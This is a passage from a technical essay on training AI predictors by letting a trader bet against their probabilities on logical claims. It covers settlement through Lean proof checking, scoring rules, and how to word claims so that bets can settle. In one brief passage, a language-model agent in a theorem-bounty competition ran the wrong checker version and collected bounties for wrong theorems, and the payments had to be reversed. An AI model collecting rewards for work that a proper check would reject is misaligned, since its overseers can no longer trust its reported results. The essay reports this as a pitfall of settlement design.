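# Settling bets on logical claims when training predictors against traders

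## How a predictor can be trained by betting on logical claims

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). The method treats each probability as a price. If a statement has probability 0.7, anyone may buy or sell, for 70 cents, a share that pays 1 dollar if the statement is true. Traders look for mispriced statements while a theorem prover slowly works through the proofs. Roughly, the prices are good if no reasonably fast trader can keep making money from them forever.

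The algorithm that achieves this is far too slow to use, but its structure suggests a way to train a machine-learning model. The model, or predictor, gives a probability for each claim in a batch. A second program, the trader, bets against those probabilities. A settlement source, such as a proof checker, a finished computation or an event in the world, then determines what the bets pay, and both programs learn from the result. A claim that has been bet on but has no verdict yet is an open claim, and in practice there are many of these.

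### Uncertainty about logical facts

Suppose someone asks how likely it is that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The digit is fixed, and a short program could compute it. But a person who has not run the program is uncertain, and 10% seems the sensible probability to assign.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that answer. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1+1=2" implies "the digit is a 7", because a true statement follows from anything. The laws of probability require that whenever A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. So a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, which requires having already worked out every logical consequence of everything.

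The classical argument for those laws is that a reasoner whose probabilities break them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that wins money however things turn out. For logical facts this standard is much too strict, since a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the reasoner has missed can construct a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken it by requiring the bookmaker to be a program that runs in reasonable time and to make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

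### The logical induction criterion

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, and so on, where Pₙ gives every sentence of some formal language a price between 0 and 1 on day n. A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ …, where Dₙ is meant to contain everything proved by day n.

A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and respects the connectives (for example, it makes "A and B" true exactly when it makes both A and B true). Plausible worlds can be mathematically impossible. Before the deductive process has reached the 87,653rd digit of π, that digit is 7 in some plausible worlds and 3 in others. In some it is both, until the process lists the fact that a digit has only one value.

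A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one per day. Each strategy determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to that day. An efficiently computable trader must produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Continuity allows the market to settle on prices even for sentences that refer to their own prices. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would trade at every price, so the market could never settle on one. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between.

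A trader's net worth in a given world after n days is its cash plus the value of its shares, with each share worth 1 if its sentence is true in that world and 0 if it is false. The trader exploits the market if its net worths, across every day n and every world plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process first lists the sentence on day t. Before day t, worlds where 1+1=2 is false remain plausible, because the logical connectives alone cannot rule them out. After n purchases, the trader's net worth is minus 0.50n dollars in those worlds and plus 0.50n dollars in the others. From day t onward, only the worlds where 1+1=2 is true remain plausible. If t is 100, the trader's lowest net worth in any plausible world is minus 49.50 dollars, on day 99. By day 1,000,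 it holds shares worth 1,000 dollars for which it paid 500. The trader exploits the market because its possible loss stays below 0.50t dollars while its gain grows without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all, and the deductive process later lists "A or B". The holding is then worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world, even if neither A nor B has a proof.

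A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market satisfying the criterion exists for every deductive process. Their construction merges traders into one combined trader, adding more of them each day, and searches for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain by trading.

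The criterion implies that prices can become accurate long before proofs arrive. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems that are slow to prove, so that the proof of the nth theorem arrives only on day f(n), long after day n. The price of the nth theorem on day n still tends to 1. Otherwise, a trader could repeatedly buy a share when the price dropped below 1 − ε, wait for the proof, and make a profit of at least ε. This holds even if the delay between day n and the proof grows without limit. The result matters for training because anyone who trains a predictor on settled claims hopes for similar accuracy on claims that have not settled.

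### What the deductive process supplies

The definition requires only a growing, computable list, but the useful theorems assume more. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the process as a theorem prover for a trusted theory. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

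Assuming such a prover makes the market's task easier. The prover lists only sentences that follow from the axioms, never removes one, and eventually lists every theorem. The market's accounts also leave out the computation used to search for proofs. Even in this ideal case, a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute stays open forever.

A source of settled claims that someone can actually run costs money and is not guaranteed to settle every claim eventually. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gave language models 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, written in Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. A model could settle a conjecture by proving either it or its negation. With a cap of 50 dollars per conjecture, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147. Spending ten times as much added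 roughly ten percentage points to the share settled. With a source like this, the share of claims on which the market can settle bets depends on the budget.

Soundness holds only in a weaker form. Lean's kernel guarantees the formal statement, which may differ from the conjecture a mathematician had in mind, and Adamczewski thinks at least some of the 492 probably contain such errors. Verdicts can also change. A second checker rejected previously accepted solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs on which the first checker had run out of resources, so the total fell from 147 to 144. A market that had paid out on the first verdicts would have had to reverse five payments.

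In *Agent Hunt* (Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2026), four language-model agents competed for bounties on theorems in algebraic topology, and the proof checker Megalodon checked their proofs. One agent ran the wrong version of the checker, committed wrong theorems and collected the bounties, so the organisers had to reverse the payments by resetting its balance by hand. Resetting a balance is easy enough, but if a false settlement has already changed a predictor's weights, undoing the damage probably means going back to an earlier copy of the model.

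A computation may not finish within the time allowed, and a forecasting question settles late and depends on someone's interpretation of events.

### The training loop

With a runnable settlement source in place of the ideal prover, one round of training goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws a batch of claims. Some belong to the anchor set, which consists of claims whose truth value the trainer already knows. Others stand in logical relations, such as a claim and its negation.
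2. The predictor quotes a price pᵢ for each claim i.
3. The trader reads the claims and prices and chooses a number of shares xᵢ in each, negative for a sale, within a budget: Σ|xᵢ| ≤ B.
4. The settlement source works on the claims until it exhausts its proof budget, the computation allowed for each. It returns yᵢ = 1 for true, yᵢ = 0 for false, or no verdict.
5. Each bet on a settled claim pays the trader xᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ). Bets on open claims get a provisional value.
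6. One update changes the trader's weights so as to raise its profit. Another changes the predictor's weights so as to lower that profit and to improve accuracy on the anchor set.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained language models with a close relative of this loop, and the losses below follow that design. Let W be the set of outcomes for the batch that logic and the verdicts so far leave possible. The guaranteed profit of a set of bets x at prices p is its profit in the worst of them:

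g(x, p) = min over w in W of Σᵢ xᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ)

If every claim in the batch has settled, W contains a single outcome and g is simply the profit the trader made. If none has settled, g can still be positive, because prices can contradict each other. Say the predictor quotes 0.8 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation. A trader with a budget of one share sells half a share of each and takes in 0.70. Exactly one of the two is true, so it pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.20, without any proof. (Taking the worst case is only one of the possible rules for open bets.)

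The two losses are:

Trader's loss = −E[g(x, p)]

Predictor's loss = L + λ·E[g(x, p)] + μ·E′[(p − y)²]

Here L is an ordinary training loss, for instance on questions with known answers. E averages over batches and E′ over the anchor set. λ and μ set the weight of each term. Dragonevskiy used λ = 0.3 and μ = 0.5 in the main runs. In the simplest version, training alternates between the trader and the predictor.

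For a fixed set of bets, raising pᵢ by a small amount changes the trader's profit by −xᵢ times that amount, whatever the outcome. The middle term therefore pushes up the price of whatever the trader bought and pushes down the price of whatever it sold, even when the trader turns out to be wrong. Settlements affect the predictor through this term only indirectly, by training the trader, whose bets then move the prices. This means the predictor is learning from noise while the trader is still bad at betting.

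A predictor can also be consistent without being informative. If it quotes 0.5 for every claim and every negation, a purely logical trader has nothing to exploit, but the prices contain no information. The last term of the loss prevents this, at least for claims that resemble the anchor set. In an early experiment without that term, Dragonevskiy found that half the runs sacrificed accuracy for consistency.

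### The Brier score

The quantity (p − y)² in that last term is the Brier score, the squared difference between the quoted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a constant quote of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

The square is there for a reason. Suppose a claim of a certain kind is true with probability q and the predictor quotes p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

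The second part does not depend on p. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the best policy is to quote the honest probability. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. The absolute difference |p − y| is not strictly proper. At q = 0.7 its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 1, so a predictor that had learned the right frequency would do best by quoting 1.

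Trading profit is no substitute for such a score. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that profit depends on position size, timing and appetite for risk as well as forecasting accuracy. A trader may earn little because the prices are accurate or because it makes only small bets, and its profit doesn't show which.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, give a worked case with Lean as the judge. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis and, before the main attempt on them, stated its probability of resolving each one. After exclusions, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 0.617, but it resolved only 9, a rate of 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 throughout. By the formula above,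 a constant answer of 9/87 would have scored about 0.093. A randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, so the ordering was informative even though the probabilities were far too high overall. A loss that depended only on the ordering would have missed most of the problem. Each probability was also for the claim that the model would resolve a conjecture, which is different from the conjecture itself.

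The betting term and the Brier term do not conflict at the optimum. In the earlier example, the predictor quotes 0.8 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation. Moving these quotes to the nearest consistent pair, 0.6 and 0.4, lowers the sum of the two Brier scores from 0.40 to 0.32 if the claim is true, and from 0.80 to 0.72 if it is false. Dragonevskiy proves that, in general, moving inconsistent prices to the nearest consistent ones lowers the total Brier score in every possible outcome. However, training may not reach the optimum, and making the prices of some claims more consistent may affect accuracy on others.

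### What the training version gives up

The criterion protects a market against every polynomial-time trader at once, whereas the loop protects the predictor against only one learned trader, or perhaps a handful. If that trader never detects a pattern in the claims, the betting term does not push the predictor to learn it. Low trader profit late in training may therefore mean either that the prices are good or that the trader is weak. Training a new, stronger trader against the frozen predictor would help distinguish these cases, though it could not test the prices against every possible trader.

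The guarantees of logical induction also hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "ultimately impractical". In a finite training run, no trader can exploit a predictor in the strict sense, because every trader's net worth stays bounded. The practical replacement is to measure something like guaranteed profit per unit staked on claims kept out of training. This is a reasonable measure, but a low value does not make any of the theorems about logical inductors apply to the predictor.

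The two methods also differ in when they respond to traders. The logical induction algorithm receives each day's trading strategies as functions of the prices, and solves for prices that defeat them before any trade takes place. A predictor quotes prices first and is updated afterwards, so a trader has to profit from a mistake before training begins to correct it. However, the predictor is faster, and a neural network can apply what it learns from one claim to similar claims. Whether this ability can make up for the missing guarantee is an empirical question.

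### Which parts exist

As of December 2026, no published system appears to combine a predictor that quotes probabilities, traders that learn, and a theorem prover that settles the bets. Various groups have built parts of such a system.

Dragonevskiy's work comes closest to training a predictor by betting on logical claims. It trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters against a trader computed exactly, and then, at the smallest size, against a small network that had to find the profitable bets itself. The trainer generates each batch from templates, so the possible outcomes are known in advance and settlement is exact and takes little compute. This keeps the experiment clean, but it also removes the difficulties a prover would bring, because no claim stays open for lack of computation. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) computed the largest guaranteed profit available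 against language-model forecasts of events built from stock-return data, and found substantial inconsistency. The calculation needs no outcomes, so it also works on open claims, but the paper measured existing models and didn't train any.

On the prover's side, the closest system is in *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents* (Constantine, Pan and Ganesh), where communities of agents prove theorems in a market and evolve according to their profits and losses. The results are preliminary. The market coordinates the proving, and the abstract mentions no predictor whose probabilities the profits correct. *Agora* (Ahuja, 2025) announced a market built around a shared Lean library, with reinforcement learning as the eventual aim. At the time, the participants were people, and protection against exploits in the proof checking was still limited. Brown and colleagues had agents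 work for bounties that a checker settled, but the bounties were based on estimates of effort, and the agents were not trained on their earnings.

Other work is still at the design stage. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) places logical induction in a wider family of learning systems built from internal markets, and suggests combinations with language models but does not test them. *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025) describes bets between people on whether a proof of some statement P will appear by a deadline. If Alice stakes 50 units that Charlie will have no proof by then, and Charlie stakes 50 that he will, the odds imply a probability of 0.5 that he will have one. This probability can be low even if P is true, because Charlie may not have a proof in time.

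## Writing a claim so that it can settle

A bet on P itself may stay open forever, but a bet on whether Charlie will have a proof of P by a deadline settles by that deadline. The wording of a claim therefore determines whether it can settle and what its price means.

### What a finite check can settle

Some claims can be settled just by running a computation that is sure to finish. For example, a program can settle "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" by checking the finite list of possible divisors.

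A program can test the claim "There is an odd perfect number" by checking 1, 3, 5 and so on. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) If an odd perfect number exists, the program will eventually find it and settle the claim as true. If none exists, the program will run forever without showing that the claim is false. By contrast, a single counterexample would refute Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but no number of successful checks can confirm it.

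The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A finite check cannot settle this claim either way, because any pair found could be the last, and more pairs could follow even a long stretch without one.

Logicians arrange such claims in the arithmetical hierarchy, according to how "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. The claims at the bottom have the form f(n) = 0, where a program can compute f using only loops that run a number of times known in advance. Putting "there is an x such that" in front of such a claim gives a Σ₁ claim, like the one about odd perfect numbers, and putting "for every x" in front gives a Π₁ claim, like Goldbach's conjecture. In general, a Σₙ₊₁ claim is "there is an x such that" followed by a Πₙ claim, and a Πₙ₊₁ claim is "for every x" followed by a Σₙ claim.

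The twin prime conjecture, that for every n there is a p greater than n such that p and p + 2 are both prime, is Π₂. Claims about long-run frequencies tend to be higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. For example, "In the long run, one digit of π in ten is a 7" is Π₃, because it means that for every margin of error there is a point in the expansion after which the share of 7s so far always stays within that margin of one tenth.

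*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) describes simple contracts for the two kinds of claim on the first level. A share in an existence claim pays 1 when someone produces an example. A share in a universal claim pays 1 immediately, which the holder must return if a counterexample turns up. In both cases the price can reflect the probability that the claim is true, but someone has to remain able to pay for as long as the claim stays open.

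A trainer can avoid this by putting a bound into the claim. A finite computation can settle "There is an odd perfect number with at most 100 digits", at least in principle. But this is a different claim from the unbounded one. Mathematicians have already ruled out odd perfect numbers of that size, so the bounded claim's price should be 0, which doesn't tell us the right price for the unbounded claim.

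### Truth, provability and proof by a date

A proof can settle what finite checking cannot. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would cover all the even numbers at once. However, a contract that pays when a proof appears is a contract about proofs, and it is easy to confuse the following three:

- "X is true."
- "X is provable in theory T", where T is a stated set of axioms and rules.
- "A proof of X is accepted by date D", where the contract names the judge.

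The truth contract is as hard to settle as X itself. The provability contract is Σ₁ whatever X is, because a proof is a finite text that a program can check, so a program that searches all texts in order of length will find a proof if one exists. The dated contract always settles by D. If T proves only true sentences and the judge accepts only correct proofs in T, then an accepted proof implies that X is provable, which implies that X is true. The fair price of the dated contract is therefore at most that of the provability contract, which is at most that of the truth contract.

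The gap between truth and provability is widest for an independent sentence, one that T can neither prove nor refute. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) gives an example. It is the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) takes before halting, among those that halt when started on a blank tape. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcasts about the Topic*, Elliot Glazer showed in October 2026 that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot settle the value of BB(230).

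It follows that some 230-state machine, call it M, runs forever although ZFC cannot prove that it does. There are only finitely many 230-state machines, and when one halts, ZFC can prove it by reproducing the run. If ZFC could also prove that each of the others never halts, it could prove the value of BB(230), which it cannot. The sentence "M never halts" is true, so a share in its truth is worth 1. A share in its provability in ZFC is worth 0, and so is a share in a ZFC proof appearing by any given date.

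A logical inductor working from ZFC would settle on a price for "M never halts" strictly between 0 and 1, because Garrabrant and colleagues require that a good reasoner avoid extreme probabilities without a proof, and their inductors meet this requirement. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that a market that paid out only when a claim was proved would be a market in provability. Logical induction avoids this by valuing bets in every plausible world.

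For a hard theorem, the large gap is between being provable and being proved by the deadline. The Unique Games Conjecture is about systems of simple equations in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations. It states that finding an assignment that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Suppose someone had offered all three contracts around 2009, with T as the theory built into Lean and a deadline at the end of 2020. A person who thought the conjecture was 70% likely might have paid close to 70 cents for truth, about the same for provability, and perhaps 10 cents for a proof by the deadline. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof with a Lean version, as Aaronson describes. The truth and provability shares would pay 1, but the dated share would have expired at 0 almost six years earlier. If a trainer had recorded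 that 0 as "false", the predictor would have learned from a wrong label.

The dated contract also breaks a relation that the training loop uses. The prices of a claim and its negation should sum to 1, but the prices of "a proof of X by D" and "a proof of not-X by D" should usually sum to less, because neither proof may appear by D. Suppose the true chances are 0.2 and 0.1, and the prices match them. A trader that treats the two contracts as opposites would buy half a share of each for 0.15 in total and expect a certain payment of 0.50, but it would lose the 0.15 with probability 0.7. If the trainer's list of possible outcomes omits "neither", the trainer will calculate a guaranteed profit of 0.35, and the predictor's loss will push both prices above the true chances.

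The trainer can add "neither" to the possible outcomes or change what happens to the bets when the deadline passes. The table gives the fair prices in this example under three rules.

| If neither proof appears by D | Price of X | Price of not-X | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shares pay 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Both sides get their money back | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Both shares pay 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

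Under the refund rule, a buyer at price p gains 1 − p with probability 0.2 and loses p with probability 0.1, so the buyer breaks even on average when p is two thirds. That price is the probability that X is proved by D, given that either X or its negation is. It may not be the right probability for claims that stay open. Paying 0.50 on open claims instead pulls the price of every hard claim towards one half, whatever the evidence about its truth.

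### Why checking larger and larger ranges fails

A contract on truth would avoid these problems if there were a way to settle it. For a claim like "there is an x such that, for every y, P(x, y)", an obvious idea is to check a finite window. On day t, the share would be worth 1 if some x up to t satisfies P(x, y) for every y up to t, and 0 otherwise. The hope is that this value converges to the truth as t grows.

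Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a counterexample, with P(x, y) meaning x ≥ y. The claim is then that some whole number is at least as large as every whole number, which is false. But in the window up to 1,000, the number 1,000 is at least as large as every other number. Every window has a largest number in the same way, so the claim comes out true in all of them and the share would be worth 1 forever.

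Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that even a more ingenious rule cannot settle every claim in a class that includes the Σ₄ or the Π₄ sentences. For such a class, no computable payout v(t, X) tends, as t grows, to 1 for every true X and to 0 for every false one. There is also no computable score for a quoted probability p that tends to log p for every true X and to log(1 − p) for every false one.

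The proof uses the form of the definition of a limit. "v(t, X) tends to 1" means that for every margin there is a day such that, on every later day, v is within that margin of 1, which is a Π₃ sentence. A working payout rule would therefore translate every claim in the class into an equivalent Π₃ sentence. The paper uses Tarski's theorem, that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, to show that this is impossible.

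A standard result in computability theory, Shoenfield's limit lemma, puts the barrier lower. If the payout always ends up near 1 or near 0, then "v eventually stays above one half" and "v is above one half infinitely often" hold for exactly the same claims. Truth would then have both a Σ₂ and a Π₂ description, and the set of all true Σ₂ sentences has no Π₂ description. So no single rule can pay correctly in the limit on every claim of the same form as the twin prime conjecture. (For one particular claim there is always a rule that works, either "pay 1" or "pay 0", but nobody may know which.)

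### Betting on a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose betting instead on the outcome of a game adapted from the work of the logician Jaakko Hintikka. A verifier defends the claim and a falsifier attacks it. If the claim begins "there is an x", the verifier names a finite set of numbers, and play continues with the narrower claim that one of those numbers works. If it begins "for every x", the falsifier names a finite set, and play continues with the claim that all of those numbers work. Each move removes a quantifier. When none are left, a finite computation decides who wins the dollar.

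In the x ≥ y example, the verifier moves first. Suppose the verifier names 3 and 50. The falsifier replies with 51 and wins, because neither number is at least 51. The falsifier can always win this way, by naming one more than the verifier's largest number. The window test failed because it allowed x to be the largest number in the same range as y, whereas in the game the verifier must choose x before the falsifier chooses y.

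For the twin prime conjecture, the falsifier moves first by naming a number, say 100. The verifier can answer 101, since 101 and 103 are both prime. In financial terms, a share in an existence claim gives its holder the option to exchange it for a narrower claim of their choice, while a share in a universal claim obliges its holder to exchange it for a narrower claim that the opponent chooses.

The market consists of programs that both trade and play, each with its own money and a limited amount of computation per day. The total money that ever enters the market is finite. The price of X balances demand for X against demand for not-X, and the buyers of X then play against the buyers of not-X. Every dollar won on one side is lost on the other, so no program's cash can grow without limit while its losses stay bounded. Prices must also converge, because if a price kept moving between two levels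 forever, a program could buy at the lower level and sell at the higher one without playing.

By the main theorem, the price of a claim converges to 1 if the verifier has a computable winning strategy, meaning a program that beats every computable strategy of the falsifier. If it didn't, a program could keep buying the claim at a discount, as with slow theorems in logical induction, and collect by playing the winning strategy instead of waiting for a proof. If the falsifier has a computable winning strategy, the price converges to 0 by the same argument. The contract doesn't refer to a theory such as ZFC. For "M never halts", the falsifier must name a step at which M halts, and if the claim is true, every answer loses.

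But the proof appears to need an extra condition. If a claim of the twin prime form is true, the verifier can win by searching for a pair beyond the falsifier's number. If it is false, the falsifier can win by naming a number beyond the last pair, and a program can have that number written into it. One side always has a computable winning strategy, so the theorem would imply that computable prices converge to the truth on every Π₂ claim, which the limit lemma rules out.

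The trouble seems to come from letting players pass while they compute their next move. A verifier who faces a number beyond the last pair can search forever without conceding, and the falsifier never collects. A practical contract would need a deadline for each move. Its price would then be the probability that the verifier finds winning moves in time, which can be much lower than the probability that the claim is true.

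Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that their theorem does not cover claims for which neither side has a computable winning strategy. The prices of those claims still converge, but the limits do not form an ordinary probability distribution. Traders also lack the usual incentive to push the price to their own probability that the claim is true, because being right about the claim doesn't help a trader who cannot find the winning moves. In practice, they add, playing one side may take more computation than playing the other, which would distort the price. They suggest a separate market in which traders hire players, so that the cost is visible.

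An automated market maker, which quotes prices and takes the other side of every bet, would also have to play the games, and it isn't obvious how. The predictor has this role in the training loop, so it would need a second skill, finding examples and counterexamples. Its losses would then come from both bad probabilities and bad play. The work is theoretical and includes no experiment to show how large that problem would be.

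### Expert consensus as a settlement rule

Settling a claim by what most experts believe can go wrong, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis illustrates. The method is easy, though, and it gives an answer for many claims that nobody has proved or disproved.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of n true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition requires at least one of three stated values. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that exponential growth is unavoidable. More exactly, they proposed that there is a δ greater than 0 such that, for every program and every constant c, there is an instance on which the program fails to give the right answer within c·2^(δn) steps. This is a Σ₃ claim, so no finite check can settle it either way.

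Many experts nevertheless treated it as very probably true. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, told students that exponential hardness seemed a reasonable strengthening of P ≠ NP, and MIT lecture notes described the known algorithms partly to explain why people believed the hypothesis. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers assumed it. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the news on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, on 28 October under the title "The Exponential Time Refutation". Aaronson reports that the new algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is eventually smaller than 2^(δn) for every positive δ.

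Suppose a trainer had settled the hypothesis as true in 2024 based on expert opinion. A predictor that quoted 0.95 would have received a Brier score of 0.0025, and one that quoted 0.6 would have received 0.16. Against the real outcome, their scores are 0.9025 and 0.36, so training would have rewarded the worse forecast. It would also have penalised a trader who sided with Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading researcher who had publicly doubted the hypothesis. Williams told AFP that he felt vindicated, as reported in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

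A trainer can't fix this by discounting consensus by a fixed amount, because the errors go in both directions. Many of Moshkovitz's colleagues doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, which turned out to be true. Believing a claim can also make people less likely to look for evidence against it. An OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood then suggested in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* (2026) that people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture. So a trader who wants to bet against the consensus often has little published work to draw on.

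Errors of this kind also spread to other claims. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that the refutation might affect around 50 of his papers, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* (2026). Many results in this area have the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, then problem Q has no fast algorithm", and these are still theorems. But a market that had settled the hypothesis as true might also have settled "problem Q has no fast algorithm" as true for hundreds of problems, and would now have to review all of those payments. Writing the assumption into the claim is much safer.

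Acceptance by a journal is a narrower rule than consensus, but it can fail too. In 2025 *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a paper that claimed to prove P ≠ NP. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) objected that the argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms and falls far short of a proof. A guest post on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) called for the paper's withdrawal, and the blog later linked to a reply from the paper's authors. A contract that paid on peer-reviewed publication would have paid out on this paper.

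The predictor and the trader may still use expert opinion as evidence when they set prices or place bets. A claim can also be about expert opinion, for example that most respondents to a certain survey will say they believe P ≠ NP. Such a claim settles when the survey results come out.

### A checklist

Before anyone bets on a claim that a proof is to settle, the trainer should write down four things.

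1. The theory in which the proof must be valid. ZFC cannot prove "M never halts", but ZFC with that sentence added as an axiom proves it in one line. Lean's built-in theory is somewhat stronger than ZFC, so a Lean proof does not automatically show that a ZFC proof exists.

2. The exact statement, with the version of every definition it uses. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the accompanying paper, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* (2026). The weaker bound is enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it would not settle a claim that quoted the paper's bound.

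3. The deadline, and the event that must happen by then. OpenAI's model found its refutation on 16 October, Lean verified it the next day, and the company announced it on 26 October, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026) reports. With a deadline of 20 October, a contract on a Lean check would have paid and a contract on a public proof would not. The trainer should also decide whether older proofs count. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, explained in The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* (2025) that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

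4. What the bets pay if the deadline passes with neither a proof nor a refutation. If the trainer chooses this rule only after seeing which claims are still open, the earlier prices have no clear meaning, because the predictor quoted them without knowing what a share would pay.

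## Settling claims with proof assistants and automated provers

Once the trainer has fixed the theory, the exact statement, the deadline and the payout at expiry, software can do most of the remaining work. An automated prover searches for a proof, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks any proof it finds. This is the closest practical substitute for logical induction's ideal theorem prover, and researchers have published much about the resources it needs and how often it goes wrong.

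### The procedure

In 2015 the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured, among other things, that 1, 4 and 6 are the only whole numbers that can be written as π(k(k+1)) + π(m(m+1)/2) in exactly one way. Here k and m are positive whole numbers, and π(x) is the number of primes up to x. This is one of the 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) that Adamczewski gave to language models. Settling a claim like this takes five steps.

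1. Translate the claim. A person or a language model writes it as a formal statement S, where possible using the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The trainer fixes S before anyone bets.
2. Search for a proof of S and for a proof of its negation, with the same proof budget for each. The negation should be S with "not" in front of it, because a separate translation of the English negation could introduce a mismatch.
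3. Check any proof with the kernel, in a clean installation that the prover cannot touch, and compare the statement it proves with the trainer's own copy of S.
4. List the axioms that the proof uses. Ordinary Lean proofs need at most three: one that treats equivalent statements as equal, one about forming quotients, and the axiom of choice. Anything else on the list needs an explanation.
5. Record the claim as proved, refuted or open, together with the budget, the software versions and, for an open claim, the reason.

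A Claude model refuted Sun's conjecture for 41 dollars by proving in Lean that 51,156 also has exactly one representation, with k = 16 and m = 1,119. A prover that searched only for a proof of the conjecture would never have settled it.

Unlike step 2, Adamczewski's setup gives the model a single budget and lets it choose whether to work on proving or refuting the claim. This saves money, since at most one of the two searches can succeed. But a model that assigns a high probability to a conjecture may spend almost nothing on refuting it, so false conjectures that look true tend to stay open. Equal budgets for proof and refutation remove this source of imbalance, though some claims are still much harder to prove than others are to refute.

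### Why checking is cheap and search is expensive

A formal proof spells out every step, so the kernel only has to check that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The work of checking grows roughly with the length of the proof. But the prover has to find the steps. If there are ten plausible steps at each point and the proof takes 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences to consider. A good prover spends less time on bad steps, but it isn't guaranteed to find a proof soon.

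There is no general way to calculate how long to search for a proof. If a program could compute, from any statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one, then another program could decide whether the statement is provable by checking every text up to that length. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for all statements, so no such limit is computable. Any rule for setting proof budgets will therefore leave some provable claims open.

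The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much faster checking a proof can be than finding one. The search took about six weeks and produced more than 17 million lines of Lean. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes.

Checking is not always this easy, because one short step can require a long calculation. In *h1* (2026), every attempt by the h1 prover on one Erdős problem ran into Lean timeouts. The record should distinguish claims that timed out from those for which the prover found nothing, since giving the checker more time may be enough to settle them.

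### What current provers settle
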